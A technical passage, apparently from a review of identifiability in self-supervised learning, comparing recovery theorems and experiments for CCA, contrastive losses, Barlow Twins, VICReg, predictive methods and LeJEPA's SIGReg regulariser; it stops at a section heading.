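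The proof starts from the limit of many negatives, where the loss approaches the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the one that the encoder implies. This cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, which requires $h$, the map from factors to outputs, to preserve dot products up to a constant. Apart from its scale, a map of the sphere that does this must be a rotation or reflection, so the encoder recovers the factors up to rotation.

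A second result covers factors spread uniformly over a convex region, such as a box. The density of the partner must be proportional to $e^{-\delta(s,s')}$, where $\delta$ is a distance that comes from a norm (or a suitable power of one), and the loss must use the same $\delta$. The factors are then recovered up to an affine map. Each factor is recovered separately if $\delta$ is an $L^\alpha$ distance, which depends on the sum of $|s_k - s'_k|^\alpha$ over the factors, with $\alpha \ge 1$ and $\alpha \ne 2$.

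The exception at 2 arises because rotation leaves Euclidean distance unchanged, so the axes cannot be identified from distances between partners. Rotation does change $L^1$ distance. For example, the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are 2 apart under $L^1$, but only 1.41 apart after a 45° rotation. An encoder that preserves $L^1$ distances can reorder the factors or flip their signs, but cannot mix them.

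In tests with ten factors, the average $R^2$ was 99.4% when the data met the assumptions on the sphere. It was still 98.8% for Gaussian factors with Gaussian pairs, a case neither theorem covers.

Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, remove the requirement that the factors be uniform. The factors can have any distribution whose support is connected, and they need not be independent. The partner follows

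$$p(s' \mid s) = \frac{Q(s')}{Z(s)}\,e^{-\delta(s,s')},$$

where $Q$ can be any suitable function of the partner's factors and $Z$ makes the density integrate to one. During training, a small additional network learns the part of the dissimilarity that depends on only one member of the pair, and the encoder has to account only for the distance. Matthes and colleagues prove affine recovery for InfoNCE and three other contrastive losses. Recovery is separate when

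$$\delta(s,s') = \sum_k \left(\frac{|s_k-s'_k|}{\sigma_k}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > 0,\ \beta \neq 2.$$

The main restriction is that the loss must use the right form of distance, though in practice using the wrong one seems to matter little. On 3DIdent, InfoNCE with squared distance reached an $R^2$ of about 98% whether the changes between views were Gaussian or Laplace ($\beta = 1$).

### How this differs from the Gaussian assumption

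In an appendix to their two-view paper, Han and colleagues say that a single theory of CCA and contrastive learning remains difficult because the assumptions and proofs differ. Gaussian pairs nevertheless satisfy both. For a factor with correlation $\rho$ between the views,

$$p(s'\mid s) \;\propto\; e^{-s'^2/(2(1+\rho))}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\rho\,(s-s')^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}\right).$$

This has the form that Matthes and colleagues require. The distance weights each factor differently, but an encoder with unbounded outputs can account for the weights by stretching stable factors and shrinking variable ones. A linear regression undoes this scaling, so the encoder recovers the factors up to an affine transformation.

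InfoNCE has to reproduce the whole distribution of partners, which depends on the weak factors too, so first-order dominance does not affect this argument. In the earlier example with correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, an ideal contrastive encoder with the extra learned term would keep the factor that CCA loses. The dominance experiment did not include InfoNCE, so this prediction is untested.

Stretching is impossible when every output vector must have length one, as is common in contrastive learning. In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) study this case with ten factors on a sphere, five of which change more between views than the rest. Ordinary InfoNCE recovered the five that change less, but the $R^2$ for the other five was about zero. Their variant, AnInfoNCE, learns a weight for each output along with the encoder. They prove that it recovers all the factors up to rotations within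 groups that have equal weights, and in the experiment it recovered both groups.

The table compares the assumptions.

| Result | Distribution of the factors | How the views must be related | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-view CCA | Gaussian, or one of a few other families | Jointly Gaussian (or the family's counterpart), with first-order dominance | Up to rotation |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, sphere | Uniform on a sphere | Equal spread in every direction | Up to rotation |
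| Zimmermann and colleagues, convex region | Uniform | Density falls exponentially with a known distance | Affine; separate for $L^\alpha$ with $\alpha \neq 2$ |
| Matthes and colleagues | Any, with connected support | As above, times any function of the partner | Affine; separate for $\beta \neq 2$ |
| Rusak and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | A different spread for each factor | Up to rotation within groups of equal spread |

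All these theorems make assumptions about how the factors change between views, and ordinary image augmentations may not satisfy them. On 3DIdent, Zimmermann and colleagues found that an encoder with outputs on a sphere had an $R^2$ of 65.7% when they drew the pairs from a chosen distribution, but only 45.5% when they used cropping, recolouring and other standard augmentations. Rusak and colleagues found that the distribution of a factor's changes under augmentation can have two separate peaks, which none of the theorems covers. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) adds that when the views come with the data, as with two sensors recording one event, researchers have to justify the assumptions case by case.

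Better recovery does not always help classification either. On ImageNet, AnInfoNCE raised the average accuracy of predicting which augmentations had been applied to an image from 74.4% to 79.3%, which suggests that the encoder kept more of the variable factors. But object classification accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.0%.

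## When the views share only some of the factors

Most of the recovery theorems so far assume that every factor changes between the views but stays correlated. Image augmentation, however, can leave some factors unchanged. Recolouring a photograph of the mug greatly changes the apparent lighting but leaves the mug's shape identical. A factor that is identical in both views has a canonical correlation of 1, which the two-view CCA theorem excludes because agreement then doesn't favour a linear function over any other. We can expect at most block recovery of the unchanged factors.

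### Shared and private factors

Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, treat Deep CCA and methods like Barlow Twins as one problem, maximising the correlation between paired outputs. In their model, the two views are

$$x = g(c, p), \qquad x' = g'(c, p'),$$

where $c$ contains the shared factors, which are identical in both views, and $p$ and $p'$ contain the private factors. The three groups are independent of one another, but factors within a group can be dependent. The generators are smooth and invertible, and they may differ, as they would for a video and its soundtrack.

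Treating the methods as one problem makes more sense here than for Han and colleagues' data, because the Barlow Twins loss can reach zero here and could not there. It reaches zero only when paired outputs agree perfectly and different outputs are uncorrelated. At zero loss, the outputs satisfy the soft penalty exactly and, apart from scale, meet the same conditions as Deep CCA's outputs.

Each encoder in the theorem has one set of outputs for the shared factors and another for the private ones. The shared outputs must be white and correlate as strongly as possible with the other encoder's shared outputs, and each encoder must be invertible. With unlimited data and the right number of outputs in each set, the shared outputs then equal $\gamma(c)$, an invertible function of the shared factors $c$.

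Perfect agreement is possible, so every optimal pair of encoders achieves it. If $p$ varies while $c$ and $p'$ stay fixed, the second encoder's outputs don't change, so the first encoder's shared outputs can't change either and therefore don't depend on $p$. The matrix of derivatives of the whole encoder then has a block of zeros, and its determinant is the product of two smaller determinants, one of which is the determinant of $\gamma$'s own matrix of derivatives. Because the encoder is invertible, neither can be zero. This shows only that $\gamma$ is invertible near each point. With two or more shared factors, $\gamma$ could still give two distant scenes the same shared outputs if their private outputs differed.

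The invertibility condition matters because neither Deep CCA nor Barlow Twins imposes it. Lyu and colleagues encourage invertibility by adding a network that reconstructs each observation from the encoder's outputs.

### Keeping the private factors separate

The theorem does not stop the private outputs from also containing shared factors. To prevent this, Lyu and colleagues require the two sets of outputs, $z_S$ and $z_P$, to be independent. They prove that the private outputs are then an invertible function of the private factors alone. In training, they replace the requirement with a penalty,

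$$\max_{\varphi,\,\tau}\ \frac{\left|\operatorname{Cov}[\varphi(z_S), \tau(z_P)]\right|}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[\varphi(z_S)]\,\operatorname{Var}[\tau(z_P)]}}.$$

Two small networks, $\varphi$ and $\tau$, search for functions of the two sets that correlate, while the encoder learns to leave them nothing to find. The penalty is the first canonical correlation of a nonlinear CCA between the encoder's own shared and private outputs. If it is zero over all possible functions, the two sets are independent. (That claim is correct, although the proof in the appendix wrongly treats zero covariance as equivalent to independence.)

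Lyu and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 synthetic pairs with two shared factors and one private factor per view. They estimated mutual information, which is zero for independent variables and grows with dependence. In the first view, the mutual information between the shared outputs and the shared factors was 2.32 when the encoder was trained only to match the views, and 2.43 with the reconstruction and independence terms. These terms affected the private output much more. Its mutual information with the private factor rose from 0.45 to 1.22, and its mutual information with the shared factors fell from 0.39 to 0.04. But raising the weight of the independence term from 0.1 to 100 reduced the shared outputs' mutual information with the shared factors from 2.41 to 0.80.

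The two shared factors are the coordinates of a point very close to a circle, so they amount to little more than one factor, the angle. This makes the test less demanding than it looks, and the results provide little evidence about whether an encoder can lose one of several shared factors.

Lyu and colleagues also tested the separation on images of cars. They combined the shared outputs for one car with the private outputs for another and generated a new image from them. With the independence penalty, the new image showed the first car's type from the second car's viewing angle. Without the penalty, the private outputs could still contain information about the type. Tests with simple shapes and handwritten digits gave similar results.

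The image experiments evaluate the shared outputs through classification and clustering. For handwritten digits, one view is a rotated digit and the other is a noisy image of the same digit class. For CIFAR-10, the views are ordinary augmentations. The comparison includes BYOL, a non-contrastive method that trains one network to match a slowly updated copy of itself.

| Method | Digits: linear classifier error | Digits: clustering accuracy | CIFAR-10: linear classifier accuracy |
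|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 13.40% | 37.35% | – |
| Deep CCA | 2.87% | 97.02% | – |
| Barlow Twins | 2.05% | 98.06% | 82.8% |
| BYOL | 2.67% | 95.56% | 84.2% |
| Lyu and colleagues' method | 2.81% | 97.03% | 84.2% |

All the methods evidently keep the class, which the views share. But a representation can contain the class and lack other shared factors, so these scores do not establish block recovery.

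A third theorem bounds how strongly the shared outputs respond to private factors when data is finite, and the bound shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Richer encoders can undo the generator more accurately but need more pairs.

### Agreement with maximal entropy

It is often unrealistic to assume that shared and private factors are independent. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem that does not assume it. The paper calls the unchanging factors content and the changeable ones style, and style may depend on content. Both views come from the same generator, which must be smooth with a smooth inverse. The factors must have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere. Every style factor must have some chance of changing between the views, and when it changes, it must be able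 to take any value close to the old one.

The encoder need not be invertible. It has as many outputs as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1, and it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z - z'\|^2 - H(z),$$

where $H$ is the differential entropy, a measure of how widely and evenly the outputs spread. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that every smooth encoder that minimises this loss recovers the content as a block.

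On the unit cube, only the uniform distribution maximizes entropy. Some function of the content always produces this distribution, and its outputs agree perfectly across views because both views have the same content. An encoder can therefore optimize the agreement and entropy terms at once, so every optimal encoder must do so. Its outputs cannot depend on style, because some changes of style would then make them differ between views. Since the outputs are also uniform, they must be an invertible function of the content.

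This result applies most directly to contrastive learning, because InfoNCE with many negatives approximates an agreement term plus an entropy term. In a simulation with five content and five style factors, an encoder trained with InfoNCE had a nonlinear $R^2$ of at least 98% for content in all four versions of the data. Its $R^2$ for style was 7% when all the factors were independent and 80% when style depended on content. The high score for style is compatible with the theorem, because much of the style can be predicted from content when the two are dependent.

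### Why uncorrelated outputs are not enough

Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the encoder in their proof also minimises the Barlow Twins loss, but that other minimisers of that loss may not recover the content. A small example confirms this. Suppose the content consists of two independent standard Gaussian factors, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the encoder outputs

$$z_1 = c_1, \qquad z_2 = \frac{c_1^2 - 1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

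These outputs omit $c_2$, but they have unit variance, are uncorrelated and agree perfectly across the views. The Barlow Twins and VICReg losses are therefore both zero, and the Deep CCA objective reaches its maximum of 2, just as they would if the encoder had output $c_1$ and $c_2$.

A larger decorrelation weight or exact whitening would not help here, because the outputs are already white. The encoder in the example violates the invertibility condition of Lyu and colleagues, and the entropy condition also excludes it. Its two outputs always lie on a parabola, which has zero area, so their joint differential entropy is minus infinity.

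The covariance matrix $\Sigma_z$ sets only an upper limit on entropy,

$$H(z) \le \tfrac12 \log\det(2\pi e\,\Sigma_z),$$

with equality only for Gaussian outputs. For two white outputs the limit is 2.84. The pair $c_1, c_2$ reaches it and the parabola falls infinitely short, but a loss that depends only on variances and covariances cannot distinguish them.

### What augmentations actually preserve

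To test their theory on images, von Kügelgen and colleagues made Causal3DIdent, an extension of 3DIdent with seven kinds of object and dependencies between the factors. Hares, for example, tend to match the colour of their surroundings. The team created pairs either by augmenting an image or by choosing a second image in which only certain factors had changed. The main tests use SimCLR, a contrastive method that trains with InfoNCE.

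When the paired views differed only in their hues, a linear classifier identified the object from SimCLR's eight outputs with 100% accuracy. When the pairs were made by colour distortion instead, accuracy was 42%, although distorting colours does not change what the object is. With small crops alone, accuracy was 14%, which is chance level for seven classes, while the $R^2$ for background hue was 100%. Combining small crops with colour distortion raised accuracy to 100%.

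The theorem does not predict these losses. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that augmented images fall outside the range of the original generator. For instance, hue is a single factor in the dataset, but colour distortion changes colour in several ways. The encoder may use new features that happen to be stable instead of using the class. The theorem also assumes continuous factors, whereas the class is discrete.

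The paper's appendix repeats part of the experiment with Barlow Twins, a non-contrastive method. The next table compares the methods for small crops with colour distortion. The first row gives classification accuracy and the others give nonlinear $R^2$.

| Factor | SimCLR | Barlow Twins, weight 0.0051 | Barlow Twins, weight 0.051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object class | 100% | 81% | 99% |
| Object position | 69% | 39% | 63% |
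| Object rotation | 56% | 30% | 52% |
| Spotlight position | 93% | 42% | 88% |
| Object hue | 30% | 47% | 32% |
| Spotlight hue | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Background hue | 2% | 85% | 16% |

At the default weight, Barlow Twins recovers the class, positions and rotation less well than SimCLR, and it keeps the background hue that SimCLR discards. A tenfold increase in the weight removes most of the difference. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that the Barlow Twins results mirror SimCLR's and are robust to the weight, which is true of many of their comparisons but not of this one.

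The lower scores at the default weight fit the earlier calculation that a weak decorrelation penalty lets outputs duplicate one another, but that calculation does not explain why the background hue survives. The pattern also does not hold for every augmentation. With large crops and colour distortion, the same increase in weight lowered the score for the spotlight's position from 32% to 23%.

### Signals that change between the views

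The theorems of Lyu and colleagues and von Kügelgen and colleagues need shared factors to be identical in both views, which rules out a moving object in a video. In September 2026, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, removed this requirement. In their model, an observation $x = g(s, n)$ combines a signal $s$, which is partly predictable from its context, with a nuisance $n$, which is not. The context might be the earlier frames of a video. The theorem has five assumptions:

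- Once the signal is known, the context gives no further information about the nuisance.
- Given the context, the signal follows an exponential-family distribution, such as a Gaussian with fixed covariance, and the learned model has a distribution of this kind too.
- Training reaches an ideal optimum, where the model's predictions match the distribution of the representation exactly and the representation keeps all the predictable information.
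- Contexts vary enough to shift the distribution of the signal in every direction.
- No part of the signal's statistics is redundant.

In the Gaussian case, with the context's representation written as $z_k$ and a learned predictor as $\mu$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z - \mu(z_k)\|^2 - H(z).$$

The theorem then gives $s = Az + b$ for some matrix $A$ and vector $b$, so a linear regression recovers the signal exactly. Mikulasch and Zenke also formalised the main theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

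The main step of the proof compares two contexts, $k_0$ and $k_1$. Because the representation keeps all the predictable information,

$$\log\frac{p(s \mid k_1)}{p(s \mid k_0)} = \log\frac{p(z \mid k_1)}{p(z \mid k_0)}.$$

For Gaussians with fixed covariance, the left side is linear in $s$ and the right side is linear in $z$, apart from constants. Each further context gives another linear equation, and with enough of them we can solve for $s$. Affine recovery is possible because the signal is only partly predictable. If it were identical in both views, these Gaussian distributions would not exist, and nothing would rule out a nonlinear distortion.

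Another theorem covers the case where training is imperfect. It assumes a standard Gaussian signal with equally predictable factors, and as many outputs as factors. If the objective falls short of its best value by $\Delta$ and the context predicts a share $\rho^2$ of each factor's variance, the total squared error of the best affine reconstruction is at most $(e^{2\Delta}-1)/\rho^2$. For a shortfall of 0.01, this bound is about 0.025 when $\rho = 0.9$ and about 0.22 when $\rho = 0.3$.

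### The choice of entropy estimate

Training requires estimating the entropy of the outputs, and Mikulasch and Zenke compare four ways to do this. They generated sequences with 5 to 20 signal factors and 15 nuisance factors, and set $\rho = 0.9$ throughout. The table shows the $R^2$ for the signal.

| Entropy estimate | 5 factors | 10 factors | 15 factors | 20 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein (estimates only the gradient of the entropy) | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
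| Log-determinant of the covariance matrix | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Nearest neighbours | 99% | 92% | 83% | 67% |
| Kernel density | 83% | 64% | 52% | 44% |

Mikulasch and Zenke relate the log-determinant estimate to VICReg, but the estimate's high scores are not evidence that VICReg would do as well. If two outputs become copies, the determinant is zero and the log-determinant loss is infinite. VICReg's covariance penalty for the same copies is finite, so a gain in agreement can outweigh it.

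As with any loss based on covariances, the log-determinant can let a nonlinear function of a very stable factor displace a weak factor, as in CCA. At its best scale, an output that carries a function with correlation $\rho$ contributes $\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$ to the loss, plus a constant, so more stable functions give a lower loss whether or not they are linear. Using the true entropy would rule out this displacement. The experiment could not reveal the problem because all its signal factors had the same correlation, which satisfies first-order dominance.

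Tests on Causal3DIdent gave similar results for pairs of images in which some factors were related with $\rho = 0.9$. When the signal was the object's position, rotation and hue, the Stein estimate gave a linear $R^2$ between 92% and 98% for every signal factor. When the signal was the lighting and background, the log-determinant estimate gave an $R^2$ of only 57% for the spotlight's hue, compared with 94% for the Stein estimate. But the Stein encoder also retained some nuisance information, with an $R^2$ of 64% for one coordinate of the object's position. The theorem permits this if the encoder has more outputs than it needs for the signal.

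In a third test, Mikulasch and Zenke trained encoders on videos of a simulated hopping robot whose colours and background changed at random in every frame. A linear regression could predict the robot's state from the representation. It could not when they added a network to reconstruct the images, because the encoder then had to represent the random colours and background too.

### When the shared part is the background

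In all these theorems, how the views are made determines what the encoder should keep, which may not be what the user wants. For example, a video background that stays the same from frame to frame counts as signal.

Sobal and colleagues (2022) tested such a case in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. They generated a million short videos of a dot moving around a square and trained an encoder together with a network that predicts the next representation from the current one and the dot's next movement. VICReg's variance and covariance terms prevented collapse. The researchers then tried to read the dot's position from the representation with a linear layer.

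The method worked when a noisy background changed in every frame. It failed when the background stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos, even though Sobal and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each type and level of noise. A version trained with SimCLR's loss failed in the same way. The experiment showed only that information about the dot's position was lost. Sobal and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder followed the background instead, and they support this with a calculation. If the encoder copies independent Gaussian noise values from the background, its outputs are perfectly predictable, varied and uncorrelated, so VICReg's loss is zero.

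*H-JEPA* (2026) notes that this calculation shows only that a bad solution is possible, not that training favours it. The dot is also predictable, since the network is given each movement, but it has only two coordinates, whereas a noisy background contains many independent values and can easily fill every output. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) similarly attributes the failure of two contrastive architectures to persistent noise, which is easy to predict within a video and varies between videos, supplying the entropy that the loss rewards.

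One remedy is to train the encoder so that another layer can infer the movement from two successive representations. This inverse-dynamics method performed well with every background in Sobal and colleagues' tests, but it retains only what the actions affect. It failed in a test with three dots, where there was other information to capture. *H-JEPA* therefore adds an inverse-dynamics term to a predictive loss.

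For augmented images, the private outputs of Lyu and colleagues are another way to keep factors that change between the views. A simpler option is to use an earlier layer of the network. In one of von Kügelgen and colleagues' tests, the positions of the object and spotlight changed between the views. The final outputs had an $R^2$ of 0% for the spotlight's position and 1% for the object's horizontal position, but an earlier layer with 100 outputs had 59% and 78%. The earlier layer therefore preserved two style factors, although von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that it is useful because it preserves content, not style.

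## LeJEPA: constraining the whole distribution of the representation

Barlow Twins, VICReg and exact whitening control only variances and correlations, so they cannot distinguish two independent Gaussian factors from the white parabola of the previous section. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) instead constrains the whole distribution by pushing the representation towards an isotropic Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one. The name stands for Latent-Euclidean joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that predicts the representation of one view from that of another.

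Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian target to help with later prediction tasks, not to recover the generative factors. They show that, for a fixed total variance, it minimises the bias of two standard predictors, nearest neighbours and kernel regression, when the later task is unknown.

### How SIGReg tests for a Gaussian

Comparing distributions directly is hard in hundreds of dimensions. The regulariser, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), relies on a theorem of Cramér and Wold: two distributions are equal if and only if their projections onto every line are equal. At each training step, SIGReg does the following:

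1. It draws random directions, typically about 1,000.
2. It projects the batch onto each direction $a$, which gives $n$ numbers $u_j = a^\top z_j$.
3. It computes their empirical characteristic function, $\hat\varphi(t) = \frac1n\sum_j e^{itu_j}$, at 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5.
4. It compares this with $e^{-t^2/2}$, the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, using the Epps–Pulley statistic

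$$n\int \left|\hat\varphi(t) - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt,$$

where the weight $w$ is largest near zero.

The penalty is the average of this statistic over the directions. LeJEPA multiplies it by a recommended weight of 0.05 and adds it to a squared distance between views, which has weight 0.95.

An X-shaped distribution shows why the extra directions help. Let $z_1$ be a standard Gaussian and let $z_2$ be $z_1$ or $-z_1$ with equal probability. Both coordinates are standard Gaussians and uncorrelated, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are essentially zero. But the projection onto the diagonal is zero half the time, and its characteristic function at $t=2$ is 0.51, compared with 0.14 for a Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun placed an X like this in two of 512 coordinates and minimised SIGReg directly on the points. With only 16 new random directions per step, the X spread out into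 a Gaussian.

Balestriero and LeCun also considered matching moments, such as skewness and kurtosis. No finite list of moments determines a distribution, and high moments make gradients unstable because a few extreme values dominate them. The characteristic function avoids this instability because it is bounded. If the test checked only the mean and standard deviation of each projection, SIGReg would target zero mean and identity covariance, as VICReg does. They describe VICReg as this degenerate case, though the formulas still differ because VICReg weights variance and covariance separately.

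### The recovery theorem

Gaussian outputs alone do not guarantee recovery. If we rotate every point of a two-dimensional Gaussian about the origin by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin, the points are twisted into a spiral, but their distribution is still exactly Gaussian. An encoder that output this twisted version of the factors would satisfy SIGReg perfectly without recovering them, so the requirement that views agree has to rule out such encoders.

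Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove when it does. They make three assumptions about the factors:

- **Independence.** The factors are independent and change independently.
- **Stationarity.** They have the same distribution in both views.
- **Additive noise.** Each factor's second value is a function of its first value plus noise, and the noise does not depend on the first value.

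For the positive result they also assume standard Gaussian factors and a linear change with the same correlation $\rho$ for every factor,

$$s' = \rho s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is independent standard Gaussian noise. The linear form is a separate assumption. The first version of the paper derived it from the other conditions, but the revised version gives a counterexample: reversing the sign of every value between −1 and 1 also leaves a Gaussian unchanged.

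The encoder has as many outputs as there are factors, $d$, and minimises $\mathbb{E}\|h(s')-h(s)\|^2$ with exactly Gaussian outputs. Since the variances are fixed, this means maximising the correlation of each output with its counterpart. In the Hermite expansion from the CCA proof, let $w_k$ be the share of an output's variance in terms of degree $k$. The output's correlation across the views is

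$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots \le \rho,$$

with equality only if the output is linear. The loss is therefore at least $2(1-\rho)d$, and an encoder reaches this minimum only if $h(s)=Qs$ for an orthogonal matrix $Q$. The rotation remains, and a later method called DSReg builds on LeJEPA to address it.

This proof uses the whiteness of the outputs but not their Gaussian shape, as Klindt and colleagues point out. The positive result therefore also applies to W-MSE with plain squared distance and exact whitening. It is close to a special case of the theorem by Han and colleagues, as the table shows.

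| | CCA theorem | LeJEPA theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Jointly Gaussian pairs, with extensions to four other families | Independent Gaussians with a linear change |
| Correlations across views | May differ, subject to first-order dominance | All equal |
| Generators and encoders | Two of each, which may differ | One of each |
| Number of outputs | Equal to the number of factors | Equal to the number of factors |
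| Constraint on outputs | White | Gaussian, although white is enough |
| Recovery | Up to a rotation for each encoder | Up to one rotation |

What Klindt and colleagues add is a converse and a bound on the error when training is imperfect.

### Why only Gaussian factors qualify

The converse states that if every optimal white encoder is linear, the factors must be Gaussian. Its proof treats a factor as a continuous process with constant noise strength $K$ and density $p$. The functions that stay most correlated over time then solve

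$$\frac{1}{p(s)}\frac{d}{ds}\left[K\,p(s)\,\phi'(s)\right] = -\lambda\,\phi(s).$$

The leading solution is always monotonic, so it determines the factor, but it may distort it. For a factor with mean zero, linear recovery requires $\phi(s)=s$ to be a solution, which gives

$$K\,\frac{p'(s)}{p(s)} = -\lambda s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log p(s) = -\frac{\lambda s^2}{2K} + \text{constant}.$$

This is a Gaussian density. The argument applies to continuous processes, a narrower class than the additive-noise assumption describes.

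Han and colleagues nevertheless prove affine recovery for gamma and Poisson factors. The results don't conflict, because the variance of $s'$ given $s$ grows with $s$ in their pairs, which violates the additive-noise assumption. In their gamma data, a larger $s$ makes it less certain how much of $s$ came from the part shared by both views. With unit scale, the variance is $2+s^2/18$, which is 2.5 when $s=3$ and 6.5 when $s=9$.

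The differential equation shows why this matters. If the noise strength is $K(s)=s$ instead of a constant, a gamma density proportional to $s^{k-1}e^{-s}$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{p(s)}\frac{d}{ds}\left[s\,p(s)\right] = k-s,$$

so the linear function $s-k$ is a solution. Noise that grows with the factor compensates for the skewed density.

LeJEPA's full constraint is stricter than whitening here. No rotation of gamma factors is exactly Gaussian, so regardless of how the views are related, the constraint excludes the linear solution that Deep CCA would find. If an encoder instead used a monotonic function to turn each of these gamma factors into a Gaussian, a linear regression would recover the factors with an $R^2$ of about 93%.

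### Unequal correlations

The LeJEPA theorem can do without first-order dominance only because it assumes every factor has the same correlation. When correlations differ, the Gaussian constraint might seem to make dominance unnecessary, because it excludes CCA's solution in the earlier example. There, the correlations were 0.9 and 0.5, and CCA's best pair of outputs was $s_1$ and $(s_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$. The second output is white but never falls below −0.71, so it isn't Gaussian.

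However, other nonlinear encoders satisfy the constraint and still beat the linear one. Suppose we move every point $(s_1,s_2)$ for a short time $t$ with velocity

$$(-s_1s_2,\;\; s_1^2-1).$$

This flow leaves the standard Gaussian exactly unchanged, but it adds some of the second-degree term of $s_1$ to the second output. To second order in $t$, the sum of the two correlations changes by

$$t^2\left[2(\rho_1^2-\rho_2) - \rho_1(1-\rho_2)\right].$$

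For correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, the bracket is $0.62-0.45=0.17$. The linear solution is therefore not a local optimum, although the flow is smooth and invertible and its outputs are exactly Gaussian.

The constraint helps somewhat. With $\rho_1=0.9$, this deformation lowers the loss only if $\rho_2$ is below about 0.65, while the white solution fails when $\rho_2$ is below 0.81. Between these values, a larger deformation might still have a lower loss than the linear solution.

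In an extreme case, the encoder can lose $s_2$ entirely. The digits in odd and even positions of a uniform random number are independent, so a sufficiently irregular function can turn $s_1$ alone into two independent Gaussian outputs. As $\rho_1$ approaches 1, each output becomes almost perfectly correlated across the views, and the two correlations sum to nearly 2, compared with only $1+\rho_2$ for the linear solution.

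Klindt and colleagues observed a related failure when they gave the factors unequal correlations. The encoder replaced the less stable factor with the second-degree Hermite polynomial of the more stable one. An exactly Gaussian output cannot equal this polynomial, so the encoder must have met the Gaussian target only loosely, if it was trained with SIGReg at all. The condition they derive is the doubling rule from slow feature analysis, which allows moderate differences between the correlations, so their conclusion that equal correlations are necessary is too strong.

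### When training is only approximate

Suppose the covariance matrix of the outputs differs from the identity by at most $\varepsilon$, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. Suppose also that the squared distance between views exceeds that of a linear encoder with the same total variance by at most $\delta$. For centred outputs and the Gaussian factors of the theorem, some orthogonal matrix $Q$ then satisfies

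$$\mathbb{E}\|h(s)-Qs\|^2 \le D + (\varepsilon+D)^2, \qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

A unit of variance adds $2(1-\rho)$ to the distance in a linear term and at least $2(1-\rho^2)$ in any other term. The denominator, $2\rho(1-\rho)$, is therefore the minimum extra distance per unit of nonlinear variance. Dividing the excess distance by it shows that the nonlinear variance is at most $D$. The term $(\varepsilon+D)^2$ limits how far the linear part can be from a rotation.

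The bound is tightest for moderately similar views. With $\delta=\varepsilon=0.01$, the total squared error is at most 0.02 when $\rho=0.5$, but 0.12 when $\rho=0.95$. When the views are almost identical, even a nonlinear function gives similar outputs for both, so a representation can be heavily distorted and still have a loss close to the optimum.

The bound requires only approximate whiteness, so it applies to VICReg whenever VICReg's outputs are nearly white, but it does not guarantee that they will be. For example, two identical outputs have $\varepsilon=1.41$, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

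### Why VICReg succeeds in these tests

In two dimensions, LeJEPA undid four nonlinear mixtures of Gaussian factors, including the spiral, with an $R^2$ above 97% at the best settings. The result depended on the loss weights. With a SIGReg weight of 0.5, the outputs were Gaussian but contained almost no information about the factors.

In the first version of the paper, released in May 2026, Klindt and colleagues tested up to 1,024 factors. In the revised version, they tested up to 4,096 and compared SIGReg with VICReg and InfoNCE, using a correlation of 0.95 for every factor. The table gives the $R^2$ for a batch size of 256.

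| Factors | SIGReg | VICReg | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | >99.99% | >99.99% | 95.1% |
| 16 | >99.99% | >99.99% | 99.99% |
| 128 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 56.7% |
| 1,024 | 99.96% | 99.96% | 72.0% |
| 2,048 | 99.90% | 99.91% | 72.7% |
| 4,096 | 66.3% | 65.2% | 72.7% |

VICReg's scores are very different from the 14.5% that Han and colleagues measured with ten Gaussian factors. The equal correlations probably explain much of the difference. Copying one factor in place of another does not improve agreement here, unlike in their data, but it still incurs the covariance penalty. The earlier formula for VICReg's optimum then gives every factor the same variance in the outputs.

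The encoder also made the task easier because it had the same kind of invertible layers as the generator, so it could distort or shrink a factor but not discard one. The results list only an alignment loss and a whitening loss for VICReg, which suggests that Klindt and colleagues used a simplified version instead of the usual three-term loss. The test shows that a covariance penalty can be enough when the factors are equally stable, but it does not show that VICReg's published loss keeps factors that differ in stability.

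InfoNCE failed because its similarity function had a fixed width, so in high dimensions the similarities shrank to zero and the gradient vanished. SIGReg had failed at 4,096 factors, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 raised its score to 99.94%. Klindt and colleagues attribute SIGReg's failure to having fewer examples than dimensions, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a batch of 256 had worked with 2,048 factors.

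### Non-Gaussian factors and a robot arm

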